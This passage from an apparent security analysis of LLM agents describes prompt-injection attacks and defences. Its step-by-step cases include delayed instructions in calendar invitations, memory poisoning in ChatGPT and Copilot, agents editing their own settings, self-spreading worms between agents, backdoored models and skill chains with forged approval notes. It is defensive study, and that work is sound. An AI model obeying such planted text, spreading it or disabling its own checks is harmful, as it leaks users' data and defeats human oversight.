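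The travel tasks were different because the policy allowed many of their tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. The checks didn't reduce the basic agent's completion rate there, while GPT-4o had trouble using FIDES's variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, so better models can recover some of the lost performance.

Other tests of fixed plans and labels show costs of a similar kind, though differences in models and tasks prevent a direct ranking:

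| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan without label checks, in *SPA* (2026), on AgentDojo | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| The same system with label checks | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| CaMeL with its policies on, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), on AgentDojo's Slack tasks | Not given in this comparison | 7 of 21 |
| TypeGuard, a comparable system, on the same tasks | Not given in this comparison | 15 of 21 without policies, 8 of 21 with them |

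In *SPA*, the labels stopped the last 0.4% of attacks but almost halved the work completed. The benchmark may understate the benefit of labels, which looks small next to the lost work. Foerster and colleagues note that earlier evaluations focused on attacks that add actions the user never wanted, which a fixed plan stops anyway. An attack that only changes the recipient of a planned email is a better test of labels.

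Foerster and colleagues also adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This figure is optimistic because the scoring counts a task as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeds.

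The researchers then attacked the branches with what they call branch steering. Most plans for browsing the web include a step to close a cookie notice. An attacker can put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen returns its position. The agent clicks it and arrives at the attacker's website without leaving the plan. A policy can't easily prevent this because a click, unlike "send email", has no fixed meaning.

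Controls on the agent's actions also increase computing time, which Wang and colleagues measured at up to three times the unprotected agent's. There is much less evidence from real use. A version of FIDES is deployed, but the published completion rates come from simulated tasks and don't show how often it blocks a customer's legitimate request. A company considering such a design should sort its own requests by whether the agent must take instructions from what it reads. The office figures suggest that most of an office assistant's work doesn't require this.

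### An instruction that waits for the next message

A plan protects the request it was written for, but an injected instruction can wait for the next one. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated this on their own accounts against Google's Gemini assistants. They sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, and the attack then took three more steps:

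1. The user asked about upcoming events, and the calendar agent passed the title to the orchestrator, the model that directs Gemini's other agents.
2. The instructions told the orchestrator to do nothing until the user wrote something ordinary, such as a word of thanks.
3. The user thanked the assistant, and the orchestrator called an unrelated tool.

In different versions of the attack, the assistant opened a window in the user's home, switched on a boiler, streamed video of the user through Zoom, and opened a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings. Nassi and colleagues rated ten of their fourteen attack scenarios as high risk or worse.

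The delay got around a sensible restriction. Gemini let only the orchestrator start other agents and kept each agent's context private, so the calendar agent could not open a window itself. But the calendar agent's answer was still in the orchestrator's context when the user's next message arrived. The invitation could also stay in the calendar until the user asked about it, which Brodt and colleagues class as retrieval-dependent persistence.

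Writing a new plan for each message might not help. The plan for "What is on this week?" needs only a calendar call, and the plan for "Thanks" needs none. But if the planner reads the whole conversation before writing the second plan, it also reads the attacker's title. The harness therefore has to keep outside text away from the planner in later turns too, or keep that text labeled as untrusted and refuse consequential calls.

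One defence that Nassi and colleagues propose, a limit of one agent per model run, has the same weakness. The attack uses the calendar agent in one run and the home agent in another, so it could stay within the limit. They also propose stopping the assistant from starting agents after it has used outside data, which would work if the rule lasted for the rest of the session. A third proposal is to compare what the assistant does with and without the outside data, and to ask the user whenever the actions differ. That should catch the assistant opening a window after "Thanks", but it would also interrupt every task that legitimately depends on an email or invitation.

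Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, six months before publication. In its statement, Google describes broader user confirmations for sensitive actions, better detection of suspicious web addresses, and a classifier for injected instructions. Google reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests and says the defences worked, though it gives no success rates. Only the confirmations limit the assistant's authority to open a window, and they work only if the user refuses.

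### When to ask a person

Human approval is a chokepoint only if the harness can't act without it and the person reliably refuses harmful requests. Software can guarantee the first condition, but the second depends on what the person sees and how often the agent asks.

The harness should write the approval request from the exact call it is about to make. If the model writes the description, an injection can make it describe a theft as "sending the weekly report". The request should show the action, the recipient or file, the full content, and where each argument came from. An employee who sees "This address came from an outsider's email" is much more likely to notice that a price list is being diverted. After the employee approves, the harness should make that call only once, and ask again if any argument changes.

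Showing the user an action in full may not reveal an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection can encode secrets in invisible characters, so the harness should remove these before displaying the text. A hijacked coding agent could avoid a prompt about downloading a malicious package by adding the package's name to the code and leaving the programmer to install it. Checking an email by voice, for example on a watch, is also harder than reading it on a large screen.

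People who face many approval requests may stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices that users found annoying, but they didn't measure how people respond to agents. The high approval rate among Claude Code's users is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. If one request in a thousand were malicious, users who rejected only the malicious ones would still approve 99.9% of requests.

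The share of harmful requests that people approve is still unknown, but a company can estimate it by occasionally inserting a fake one, such as a request to mail a decoy file to an unfamiliar address that the company secretly owns. If employees approve three out of ten, the path is still open 30% of the time for requests of that kind. The analyst should then record approval as a probabilistic control and not count it as part of a cut set. The same caution applies to human supervision under Meta's Rule of Two.

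Interruptions are easiest to justify when an action is rare, hard to reverse and simple for the person to judge:

| Action | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Search files or draft a reply | Proceed within the session's permissions |
| Move a meeting or edit a document that keeps old versions | Proceed, tell the employee and offer an undo button |
| Send a confidential file to an address from an outsider's email | Refuse, and let the employee send it personally if necessary |
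| Pay a new account or change a supplier's bank details | Ask, after someone has confirmed the details with the supplier by phone |
| Permanently delete files | Ask, and show which files have no backup |
| Open a window or unlock a door | Ask the person responsible for the building |

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but they left it out of their risk estimates because it puts the burden on the user. A countdown is weaker than an approval prompt because the action goes ahead if the user is looking elsewhere.

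The office assistant doesn't need to change passwords or edit its own permissions, so the company can withhold those powers altogether and keep such requests from ever reaching an employee.

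## Controlling memory, configuration and messages between agents

An injected instruction normally disappears when a session ends, because the harness discards the context. For an attack to last longer, something has to save the instruction and read it into a later context. An attack that spreads between agents also needs both steps, but a different agent reads the instruction. The attacker writes the text, but the harness saves memories, loads settings and delivers messages. A defender can therefore refuse to save or load the text, or limit what the agent can do after reading it.

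In path 3, a hostile web page gets an instruction into the office assistant's memory, and a later session loads it. The company can stop that path by making the harness get approval before it saves anything. It can't do the same for its mailbox, because the mailbox exists to receive text from outsiders. The best place to block an instruction like this depends on who can write to the store and when the agent reads it.

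### Text that waits and text that loads every time

Brodt and colleagues call persistence "retrieval-dependent" if the attacker's instructions stay in an email, document or calendar entry until the application fetches that item. A hostile email about travel expenses may do nothing for months if nobody asks about that topic. Persistence is "retrieval-independent" if the instructions are in long-term memory or settings, which the harness loads regardless of what the user asks. The model therefore always receives the instructions, though it may ignore them.

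Of the 36 cases they list, 17 involve persistence. Nine of these depend on retrieval, and six use memory or settings. In the other two, the instructions persist in a code repository and in a session that stays open.

Where the harness puts stored text in the context also matters. It may add the text to the system prompt, with the operator's standing instructions, or to the user prompt, with the current request. Zha and Wang found that models followed hostile text more often when it was in the user prompt, which is where text from 26 of their 31 writable storage places goes. They don't publish how much more often. They consider scheduled task lists especially risky because the harness reads them into the user prompt at regular intervals, without anyone asking.

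A company that wants to control its agent's memory also has to find every way of writing to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study that identifies four:

- The agent saves something explicitly.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save things as it works.
- The harness compacts a long conversation into a summary.
- The agent turns its experience of a finished task into a procedure for later ones.

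An approval prompt for explicit saves would miss a hostile instruction that survives in an automatic summary. Another study cited there planted false memories through documents and web pages, succeeding as much as 99.8% of the time on one model. When assistants later retrieved such memories, they did what the attacker intended in 60–89% of evaluations. The analyst should therefore assume that the model will try to save the attacker's text, and look for software that can block the save.

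### Giving new orders through stored text

An attacker who plants a fixed instruction has to decide in advance what the agent should do. An instruction to fetch further instructions removes that limit and gives the attacker command and control. In Brodt and colleagues' list, only ChatGPT ZombAI and Reprompt achieve this through prompts alone.

#### ChatGPT ZombAI

Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes a demonstration against ChatGPT that Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI in October 2024. It had four steps:

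1. The user had ChatGPT open a page on GitHub that contained Rehberger's instructions.
2. ChatGPT saved an instruction from the page in its long-term memory.
3. When the user started a new conversation, ChatGPT loaded the memory and opened another GitHub page.
4. ChatGPT carried out whatever that page requested, and Rehberger could publish a new page whenever he wanted something else.

In this way he changed the name that ChatGPT remembered for the user and made it generate an image. He also got data out through a Microsoft cloud storage address, which worked because the owner of a storage account can read its access logs. ChatGPT had a safeguard against visiting arbitrary sites, but it allowed both GitHub and the storage domain.

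In September 2024, OpenAI responded to an earlier version of the attack by extending the address safeguard to its iOS and macOS apps, which closed an easy way to leak data through a poisoned memory. The October demonstration still worked because ChatGPT saved the instruction and the safeguard was too permissive. Rehberger recommended asking users before saving memories, tightening the address check, and disabling automatic tool calls once untrusted text is in the conversation.

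OpenAI's newer check against an index of public addresses should stop leaks like Rehberger's, but ChatGPT could still read new instructions on a page already in the index. The security firm Radware later got past ChatGPT's protections and planted lasting instructions in its memory, according to a January 2026 news story that TripleHelix (2026) reposted as *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*.

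#### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot, needed no saved memory. *Reprompt*, by Varonis, the security company that discovered the attack, describes a link to Copilot's real website with a prompt in its address. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt in the victim's signed-in session and contacted the attacker's server. Each reply contained the next request, which could depend on what Copilot had just revealed. The session stayed valid after the victim closed the chat, so the exchange could continue.

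Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from outgoing requests, but it applied only to the first request, so the attack had Copilot repeat each one. An analyst who tests a control only once, in a fresh session, would miss a gap like this.

Microsoft received a report of the flaw on 31 August 2025 and patched it on 13 January 2026, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users* reports that the fix blocked prompt injection through web addresses. The fix evidently left a gap, because Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another link that made Copilot run a prompt as soon as the page loaded. Varonis reported that attack in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it.

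CoSnitch also included a way to write to Copilot's memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, Copilot could save the page's hidden instructions while returning a normal-looking summary. The instructions stayed until the user found and deleted them. Changing the password, ending all sessions or re-enrolling the device did not remove them, because none of those measures affects the memory.

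Microsoft's business version has more controls. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) lists a check that compares a request to save a memory with what the user asked for, an organisation-wide memory policy, and an audit log of memory updates. The check is a probabilistic control because it has to recognise a mismatch. A policy that switches memory off is structural. The log does not prevent attacks, but it lets investigators see when a memory changed, and Microsoft intends it to let them trace the memory to the content it came from.

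The business version has had memory flaws too. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers attacks on its memory that combined persistence with data theft. Microsoft has since patched the flaws. Microsoft also describes a hypothetical case in which a hidden instruction in a shared document leads the assistant to update its memory days later, in an unrelated conversation. A rule that blocks memory updates only while the document is open would not prevent this.

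### An agent that can change its own settings

A poisoned memory changes the model's requests, but a changed setting can alter what the harness allows. CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot disclosed in August 2025, let the agent change settings that governed it. Brodt and colleagues record a four-stage attack in which instructions arrive through source code, a GitHub issue or a web page. The agent then gets around a control, the change persists, and the attacker can run code on the victim's system.

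An agent that can edit its own configuration can defeat a control that would otherwise be structural. Suppose the harness reads a setting to decide whether shell commands need approval. The approval prompt runs outside the model and covers every command, but if the agent can edit the setting, an injected instruction can make it turn off the prompt and then run a dangerous command. The analyst therefore has to add "the agent can write to the settings file" as a dependency and find out who can deny that access.

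Coding agents are prone to this problem because they need to edit files. If the harness keeps its settings in the project folder, permission to edit the project includes permission to edit the settings. The company can keep the settings elsewhere and give the agent's account no right to change them. Requiring approval for each edit is a weaker control, because a programmer reviewing dozens of changes may not recognise the one that matters.

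The same goes for any file the harness treats as policy, such as the list of available tools or the allowlist for outgoing traffic. In the scripted test, the stand-in for the model should try to edit each of these files and then retry an action the harness refused.

### Text that copies itself

Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, spread between email assistants. An assistant read a hostile email, and its application kept the email in a searchable store. When the assistant later retrieved the email while writing to someone else, it copied the email's instructions into the new message. The recipient's assistant could then repeat the process. The demonstration also included data theft and spam.

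AgentHopper, which Brodt and colleagues date to December 2025, used code repositories instead, both to store its instructions and to spread them. A coding agent read the instructions in one repository and copied them into others, where more coding agents could read them.

The Morris II and AgentHopper demonstrations target types of product, so no single vendor's patch could close either attack route. Both attacks depend on an agent being able to write somewhere that other agents read. A company can limit this ability by requiring approval for any mail an assistant sends after reading an outsider's message, or by having a person review a coding agent's changes before other agents can use them.

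Brodt and colleagues also list filters that detect copying by comparing an agent's output with its input. They class these filters as remediation, because the first agent is already infected, and expect them to need frequent updates. Zha and Wang used language models to search for hostile text that keeps its effect after an agent summarises or paraphrases it. A reworded copy would be harder for these filters to match.

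#### Tests on three agent frameworks

Zha and Wang built a worm and tried it on three open-source agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. The experiments used only their own accounts and agents. One message from an account without special privileges started each attack:

1. An agent read the message in a shared channel and saved a version of it, for example in a scheduled task list.
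2. The harness later loaded the list, without anyone asking.
3. The agent posted the instructions in a shared channel.
4. Another agent read the post and did the same.

The worm infected a chain of three agents on each framework, and another chain that crossed between frameworks. Nobody had to click or approve anything after the first message. In a separate test, an agent limited to files and messages passed the instructions to an agent that could run shell commands. The second agent carried out the instructions, which gave the attack abilities that the first agent lacked.

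Both models in the test, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. They are small models, and the result doesn't show how often current frontier models would comply. The permission tests on one framework are more useful to a defender:

| What the agent could do | Did the instructions persist? | Did they spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
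| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Zha and Wang conclude that ordinary permissions are not enough, since an agent that lacks either power can do little useful work. But an agent with one narrow job may need only one of them. If it never needs to contact other agents, removing its messaging tool stops it from passing on the worm by that route, and it can still do its job.

### A different cut for each kind of storage

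For agents that need both powers, Zha and Wang look at the order of events. They call anything that can hold text and later return it to a model a "carrier". An attack through carrier *f* follows the pattern

W(*f*) ≺ R(*f*) ≺ A

where ≺ means "comes before". W is a write that puts untrusted text into the carrier, R is a read that puts the text in front of a model or other decision-making software, and A is a high-risk action, such as sending a message, running a command or saving a memory. Each event may be harmless alone. Preventing any one of them breaks the chain, so the defender can choose the one whose loss causes the least trouble for that carrier. This is the cut-set calculation again, with a fixed choice for each type of storage:

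| Carrier | Example for the office assistant | Where to cut | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-authority settings | Standing instructions and tool permissions | At writing: only an administrator can install changes | Read and follow the settings |
| Ordinary files | A draft based on a customer's email | At re-reading: the harness won't load the file while high-risk powers are available | Write the file, or reread it in a restricted session |
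| Long-term memory | The employee's preferred length for summaries | At promotion: software moves only approved types of entry into trusted memory | Suggest new memories |
| Outside text that it must read | Customers' emails, web pages and other agents' messages | At action: the harness removes high-risk powers after the read | Summarise, sort and extract information |

Locking the settings barely limits the assistant, because it has no reason to rewrite its own permissions. Locking ordinary files would stop it from saving drafts, so Zha and Wang allow it to write to them but restrict how it rereads them. Their strict rule requires all risky reads of a file to come before all untrusted writes to it. The rule allows read, read, write but not read, write, read. At run time, the harness permits the last read if it first removes the assistant's high-risk powers.

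Other software can still check the file if it returns only a limited result, such as "valid" or an error code. For example, a program could confirm that a spreadsheet has the right columns without showing the model any of the spreadsheet's text.

The harness keeps a candidate store and a trusted store for memory. The model can write suggestions to the candidate store, which the harness never loads automatically. Ordinary software promotes a suggestion to trusted memory only if it has an approved form, source and scope, carries little authority and expires within a set time. An approved form could include "Summary length: short", but it would have no field for "send the bid file to this address every Friday". Notes for a current task can skip promotion, but they expire with the task and can't contain future tool calls.

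An approved form can still contain a false fact. Matsuoka describes an agent that remembers a false payment destination from outside content and uses it weeks later in a legitimate payment. The text contains no instruction, so a form with a field for account numbers might accept it. He recommends recording where each memory came from, barring untrusted content from creating memories about policy or authorisation, and rechecking remembered facts before they lead to consequential actions.

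Restricting what the assistant can do after it reads outside content is likely to cause the most trouble. To answer a customer, the assistant has to read an outsider's message and then send one, but under the strict rule it could only draft the reply. Zha and Wang also allow the harness to ask for approval instead of refusing, but their proof relies on refusal, and asking for approval brings back the risk that a person will agree to the wrong thing.

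#### What the tests and the proof establish

Zha and Wang applied the four controls to one of the three frameworks and report that these blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated there. They say normal work continued but give no completion rates or delays, so their usability claim is hard to compare with the AgentDojo results for FIDES and CaMeL, which show large losses on some tasks.

They also prove that a worm can't complete the write, read and action sequence under their rules. The proof holds only if:

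- every risky read and high-risk action passes through the control software;
- the "untrusted" label stays with a file across sessions, even if somebody renames it;
- the system can tell clean files from outside ones at the start;
- only something outside the model can remove a label.

A shell command that copies a file without copying its label would break the second condition. To check for this, a company could have the scripted test save a marked sentence, copy it with every available tool, and try to load each copy into a session with full powers.

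### Removing what an attack left behind

If an attack gets through, ending the session clears only the current context. Matsuoka sets out a different repair for each place where an instruction may remain:

| Place | Repair |
|---|---|
| Current context | Clear it, and quarantine the email or page that brought the instruction |
| Memory, search stores and records of past tasks | Quarantine them and rebuild from entries with a known origin |
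| Startup instructions and settings | Restore a signed copy from somewhere the agent can't edit |
| Skills, plugins and packages | Uninstall them, rebuild the software and replace every password or token they could reach |
| Model weights and add-ons | Replace them with a version known to be good |

Restoring a backup may bring back poisoned memory that was saved in it. A company also needs to stop messages between agents during the repair, because an unrepaired agent can send the malicious instruction back to a clean one.

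### When spread between agents sustains itself

Whether a worm dies out depends on how many others each infected agent infects before somebody repairs it. If the average is below one, each generation of infections tends to be smaller than the last. Matsuoka shows that checking this average separately within each group of agents can give false reassurance.

His example has networked agents, which can write messages and shared files, and more isolated agents, which use some of what the networked ones produce. He invented the rates for illustration, and they don't describe any real fleet:

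| One infected agent of this class | New networked agents infected | New isolated agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | *a* = 0.75 | *b* = 0.40 |
| Isolated | *c* = 0.55 | *d* = 0.45 |

The rates within each class, 0.75 and 0.45, are both below one. If the classes couldn't infect each other, the worm would die out in both. But networked agents also infect isolated ones, whose output infects more networked agents. Starting with 100 infected networked agents, the expected numbers of new infections are:

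| Generation | No infection between classes | Networked, with infection between classes | Isolated, with infection between classes | Total, with infection between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| 2 | 56 | 78 | 48 | 126 |
| 3 | 42 | 85 | 53 | 138 |

After the first few generations, the total grows by a nearly constant factor. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table of rates:

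ρ = [*a* + *d* + √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)] / 2 = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.092

Each generation is about 9% larger than the one before, so new infections double about every eight generations. In Zha and Wang's worm, the length of a generation depended mainly on the time between scheduled readings of the task list. With hourly readings, new infections would double about every eight hours.

#### Deriving the test

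A shorter calculation shows whether the worm will grow. One infected networked agent directly infects *a* other networked agents. It also infects *b* isolated agents, and each of those starts a chain within its own class. Counting the agent that starts it, the chain has an expected total of

1 + *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *d*)

provided *d* is below one. Each isolated agent in the chain infects *c* networked agents. Going through the isolated class therefore adds *bc* / (1 − *d*) networked infections. The worm keeps growing if the direct and indirect infections together exceed one:

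*a* + *bc* / (1 − *d*) > 1

If *a* is also below one, this rearranges to

*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

In the example, *bc* is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is larger than the right-hand side, 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, so the worm grows. If *a* or *d* were above one, that class could sustain the worm on its own.

Matsuoka then supposes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported files, makes stored state unchangeable and removes infected agents faster. His invented rates fall to *a* = 0.35, *b* = 0.08, *c* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.12. This makes *bc* 0.008, far below (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) = 0.572, and the growth factor drops to 0.381. On average, one infected networked agent would lead to about 1.7 infected agents, including itself.

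The company could stop the growth by reducing only *b*, from 0.40 to below 0.25, and leaving *a*, *c* and *d* at their original values. It might do that by quarantining files from networked agents before isolated ones can read them. If the company has usable estimates of the rates, it can use the test to decide which connection to restrict first. It could get rough estimates by releasing a harmless self-copying marker in a closed test fleet and counting the copies.

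A growth factor below one doesn't protect the first agents the worm infects, and one of them may hold the only file the attacker wants. The calculation also leaves out attacks that reach many agents at once, such as a tampered update or a message broadcast to the whole fleet, because those don't need one agent to infect the next.

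## Attacks that do not run in a line

A kill chain shows an attack as a line of stages, so a control at any stage appears to stop everything after it. Real attackers can skip a stage, return to an earlier one or try several routes at once. They can also combine actions that are harmless separately, or pursue a goal the analyst never considered. Some of these only make the list of stages less useful, but others defeat a carefully chosen cut set.

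### The criticism of linear models

The best-known criticism is John Lambert's April 2015 post *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, on the Microsoft security blog *Defender Mindset*. Lambert argues that a company's computers form a graph, connected by who can log on to what. In his example, hundreds of people use one shared server, and an intruder who controls it can collect their passwords. Two of those users administer two other machines, which administrators of the company's most valuable machine also log on to. The intruder therefore has two separate routes to the most valuable machine.

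A list of stages that describes only one route has the same weakness as the lists of computers Lambert was criticising. He advises defenders to prune the graph, for instance by having fewer administrators. He also thinks defenders have an advantage because they can know their own network completely, while an attacker has to explore it piece by piece.

Other critics proposed longer chains. In 2017 Paul Pols, working with the security company Fox-IT and Leiden University, combined the 2011 chain with MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques to make the Unified Kill Chain, which has 18 stages according to Microsoft. RootGuard's *Using The Unified Kill Chain Model to Analyse Individual Cyber Attacks* explains that an attack can skip stages, repeat them or take them out of order. One stage is pivoting, in which an intruder uses one compromised machine to reach others. *Unified Kill Chain*, a set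 of notes on the model, connects pivoting with choke points.

People usually defend the 2011 chain by saying that its stages are an aid to thought. Trackr.Live, a website that describes security frameworks, comes close to this view when it gives the chain's lasting contribution as the idea that "intrusions are sequences, not events". MITRE's *Active Defense Strategy for Cyber* similarly recommends looking back over an entire kill chain when designing a defence.

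This is a good reply if the analyst uses the stages as prompts, asking at each one what the attacker would need and whether there is a way around it. It doesn't justify putting a control at one stage and concluding that the attack is stopped, because that is true only if every route passes through that stage, which only the graph can show.

### Skipped and merged stages

If an attack can skip a stage, a control at that stage isn't a cut. For example, requiring approval for saved memories stops the office assistant's attack paths through memory but leaves the direct paths open.

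Merged stages cause less trouble. An attacker might get an agent to find a file and send it out in a single tool call, but that call still needs permission to read the file and a route to the attacker. The analyst can record these two requirements separately.

An attack can skip even the entrance, the stage where hostile text reaches the model. *SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker tampers with a language model before a company installs it. While doing ordinary work, the model writes reusable instructions for itself and hides something malicious in them. The harness saves these instructions as the agent's own work and loads them during a later task, so the attacker never has to send an email or publish a web page.

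The researchers used 149 examples to train small open models to do this, and ran them in three agent programs on 30 chains of harmless tasks. The attacks were meant to leak private data, change permissions or write files without authorisation. The researchers also tested three defences: a protective prompt, a scanner for saved instructions, and a second agent that audited the first.

The attack succeeded 72.6% of the time when the harmful action had to wait until the second task and 26.6% when it had to wait until the third, averaged over the agent programs and all settings, with and without defences. For data leaks without any defence, success fell from 98.9% in a single task to 1.1% over five. The researchers attribute the drop to agents summarising memories and shortening their context, which can destroy the hidden instruction. This does little to protect a defender, because an attacker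 can choose to act early.

For the office assistant, a tampered model defeats {E,W}, the cut that keeps hostile emails and web pages out of the context. It doesn't defeat {I,F,X}, which closes the assistant's three ways out, because the model still needs one of them to send the file.

Network analysts have a similar problem with dishonest employees, who don't need to break in. Malone's *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (2016) quotes the security specialist Patrick Reidy, who says the original kill chain is excellent for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats".

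### Loops, speed and parallel attempts

Attackers also go back and try again. In 2019 the security company Carbon Black replaced the linear kill chain with a three-phase "Cognitive Attack Loop", as Technology Decisions' *Updated kill chain model could help improve cybersecurity* (2019) reports. Portnoy goes further in *From Kill Chain to Kill Cycle*, where he expects attackers to run an AI model inside the victim's network. The model could explore, write its own malicious code and adapt without contacting anyone outside. In his view, such a loop has no point between stages where a defence could interrupt it.

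That is true of a defence that waits for particular messages to cross the network's edge, but a loop alone does not defeat a cut set. Suppose an attacker tries to send the bid file as an image, fails, plants a memory, and finally gets the file out by email. Deleting the detours leaves a direct route through the same graph. Any route with loops contains a shorter one without them, so a set of controls that blocks every loop-free route also blocks every route with loops.

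This argument holds only if the graph includes everything the attacker can do and the controls never fail. Otherwise, loops help the attacker, because each return gives another chance to get past a probabilistic control or discover an action that the analyst left out.

Portnoy's self-contained attacker also has dependencies. It needs a computer that can run the model, access to the systems or data it targets, and an outbound channel if the goal is theft. Portnoy adds that it needs feedback on whether its actions are succeeding. He suggests feeding it false signals, such as credentials that appear to work or a server that pretends to accept stolen data. Deception could waste an attacker's time, but it works only if it fools the attacker's software, so it doesn't belong in a cut set.

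Speed matters more for detection. Portnoy cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another, fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025. An analyst who needed an hour to respond would have been in time at the 2021 figure but 31 minutes late at the 2025 one. Portnoy also cites figures from Mandiant, another security company, showing that the median time between an intruder gaining access and handing it over fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

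Both figures describe intrusions into ordinary networks, and they don't show how much of the change is due to AI. Portnoy's company also builds automated attack software. But a defence that relies on somebody reacting between two stages has less time than it used to.

Parallel attempts can eliminate that time. Suppose each of the office assistant's twelve paths takes an hour to try, and the first failure sets off an alarm. If an intruder tries them one after another, the company has up to eleven hours to respond. Twelve agents working at once could finish before anyone reads the alarm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also had more than one channel to use.

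A structural control works as well against twelve simultaneous attempts as against one, because nobody has to react. Alarms still help analysts find out what happened, but they may not interrupt an automated attack.

### One request to the agent, then an ordinary intrusion

An attacker can use an agent that runs code to set up an attack that continues without the agent. In the attack that Han used to compare defences layer by layer, a hostile agent persuades its target to install a program. The program then receives commands directly from the attacker and sends files directly back. Because the target agent is no longer involved, its approval prompts and checks on tool calls no longer apply.

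Han concludes that the target has "exactly one defensive opportunity", which is to refuse the installation. In his tests, whether the target refused depended heavily on how the agent program presented the request. The attacker obtained data in 12% of attacks on Hermes, which warned the model that the sender was untrusted. The rate was 24% on OpenClaw, which mentioned only how the message had arrived, and 45% on Claude Code, which added no label. A warning is easy to add and evidently useful, but it did not stop every attack.

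Han's conclusion is right about the agent, but the machine it runs on offers more opportunities. An installed program has its own dependencies, and the 2011 kill chain, which fits prompt injection poorly, describes them well:

| Stage of the second attack | What the program needs | What the defender can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Permission to run, and to keep running | Allow only approved programs, and delete the sandbox after each task |
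| Command and control | A connection to the attacker | Block all network connections except listed ones |
| Actions on objectives | Files or passwords worth taking | Put only the current task's files in the sandbox, and keep passwords outside it |

An analyst should therefore start a second chain wherever an agent can run code, and assume that the attacker controls the code. A control inside the harness counts in that chain only if the code has to go through it.

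### Permitted actions that do harm together

An attacker may not need the agent to do anything it normally refuses. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes maintenance instructions that tell an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in an internet domain's public records. Both steps are routine, but the value is a password, and the attacker can read the records. In tests with a fake password and a simulated tool, two agent programs both made the harmful request.

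Attackers can also hide instructions by splitting them across messages. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino) describes messages that each look harmless but combine into an attack when they reach the same agent. The paper concludes that filtering at the network's edge becomes obsolete because the real target is the model's context. That may be true of filters that search messages for attacks, but an allowlist for outgoing traffic still stops the stolen file, however many messages the instructions came in.

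#### What the attack records show

*AGATE* includes 153 attack records, some based on real incidents and published studies. Each record has an observed result, which may be a refusal, so 153 isn't a count of successful attacks. Some records involve only one step.

Two groups of tests suggest that ordinary-looking steps are harder for a model to refuse. In one, the material revealed the attack's purpose, and agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24. In the other, the material used routine wording, and agents carried out the attack in 23 of 52 runs and refused in 9. In many of the remaining runs, the agent did the legitimate work and left out or changed the harmful part. The groups used different scenarios and different ways of judging results, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

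The collection is also biased toward attacks that work. In its last three rounds, the researchers tested 20 candidates and kept the 14 that succeeded against at least one agent program. They report the other six separately.

#### False approval passed between skills

*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a more deliberate combination. A skill is a reusable package of instructions for one kind of task, and an agent may use several in one job. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize some files and keep the originals. One malicious skill has the agent write a progress note after finishing the summary. The note truthfully records that the summary is ready but falsely adds that an original file is approved for deletion. A later skill instructs the agent to act on the note.

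Across six models and four kinds of harmful action, the attacks succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2%. The researchers tested variations on GPT-5.4:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Separate skills, with a note claiming approval | 84.3% |
| The same skills, with a note denying approval | 27.0% |
| All the instructions in one skill | 17.4% |
| One skill that openly states the harmful goal | 3.5% |

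Putting everything in one skill also removed the saved note, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. More skills didn't always help the attacker. When the goal was to falsify the agent's output, adding a fifth skill with no function reduced success from 90.3% to 45.2%.

The note is a poor basis for permission because it can look exactly the same whether or not the user allowed the deletion. Dong and colleagues express this limit mathematically. Let FA be the chance that a rule allows a forbidden action, and FD the chance that it refuses a permitted one. If the rule uses only the note and whatever else the agent sees at that point, then

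FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the available information differs between the two situations. It is 0 if the information looks the same whether or not the action is allowed, and 1 if the two situations never look alike.

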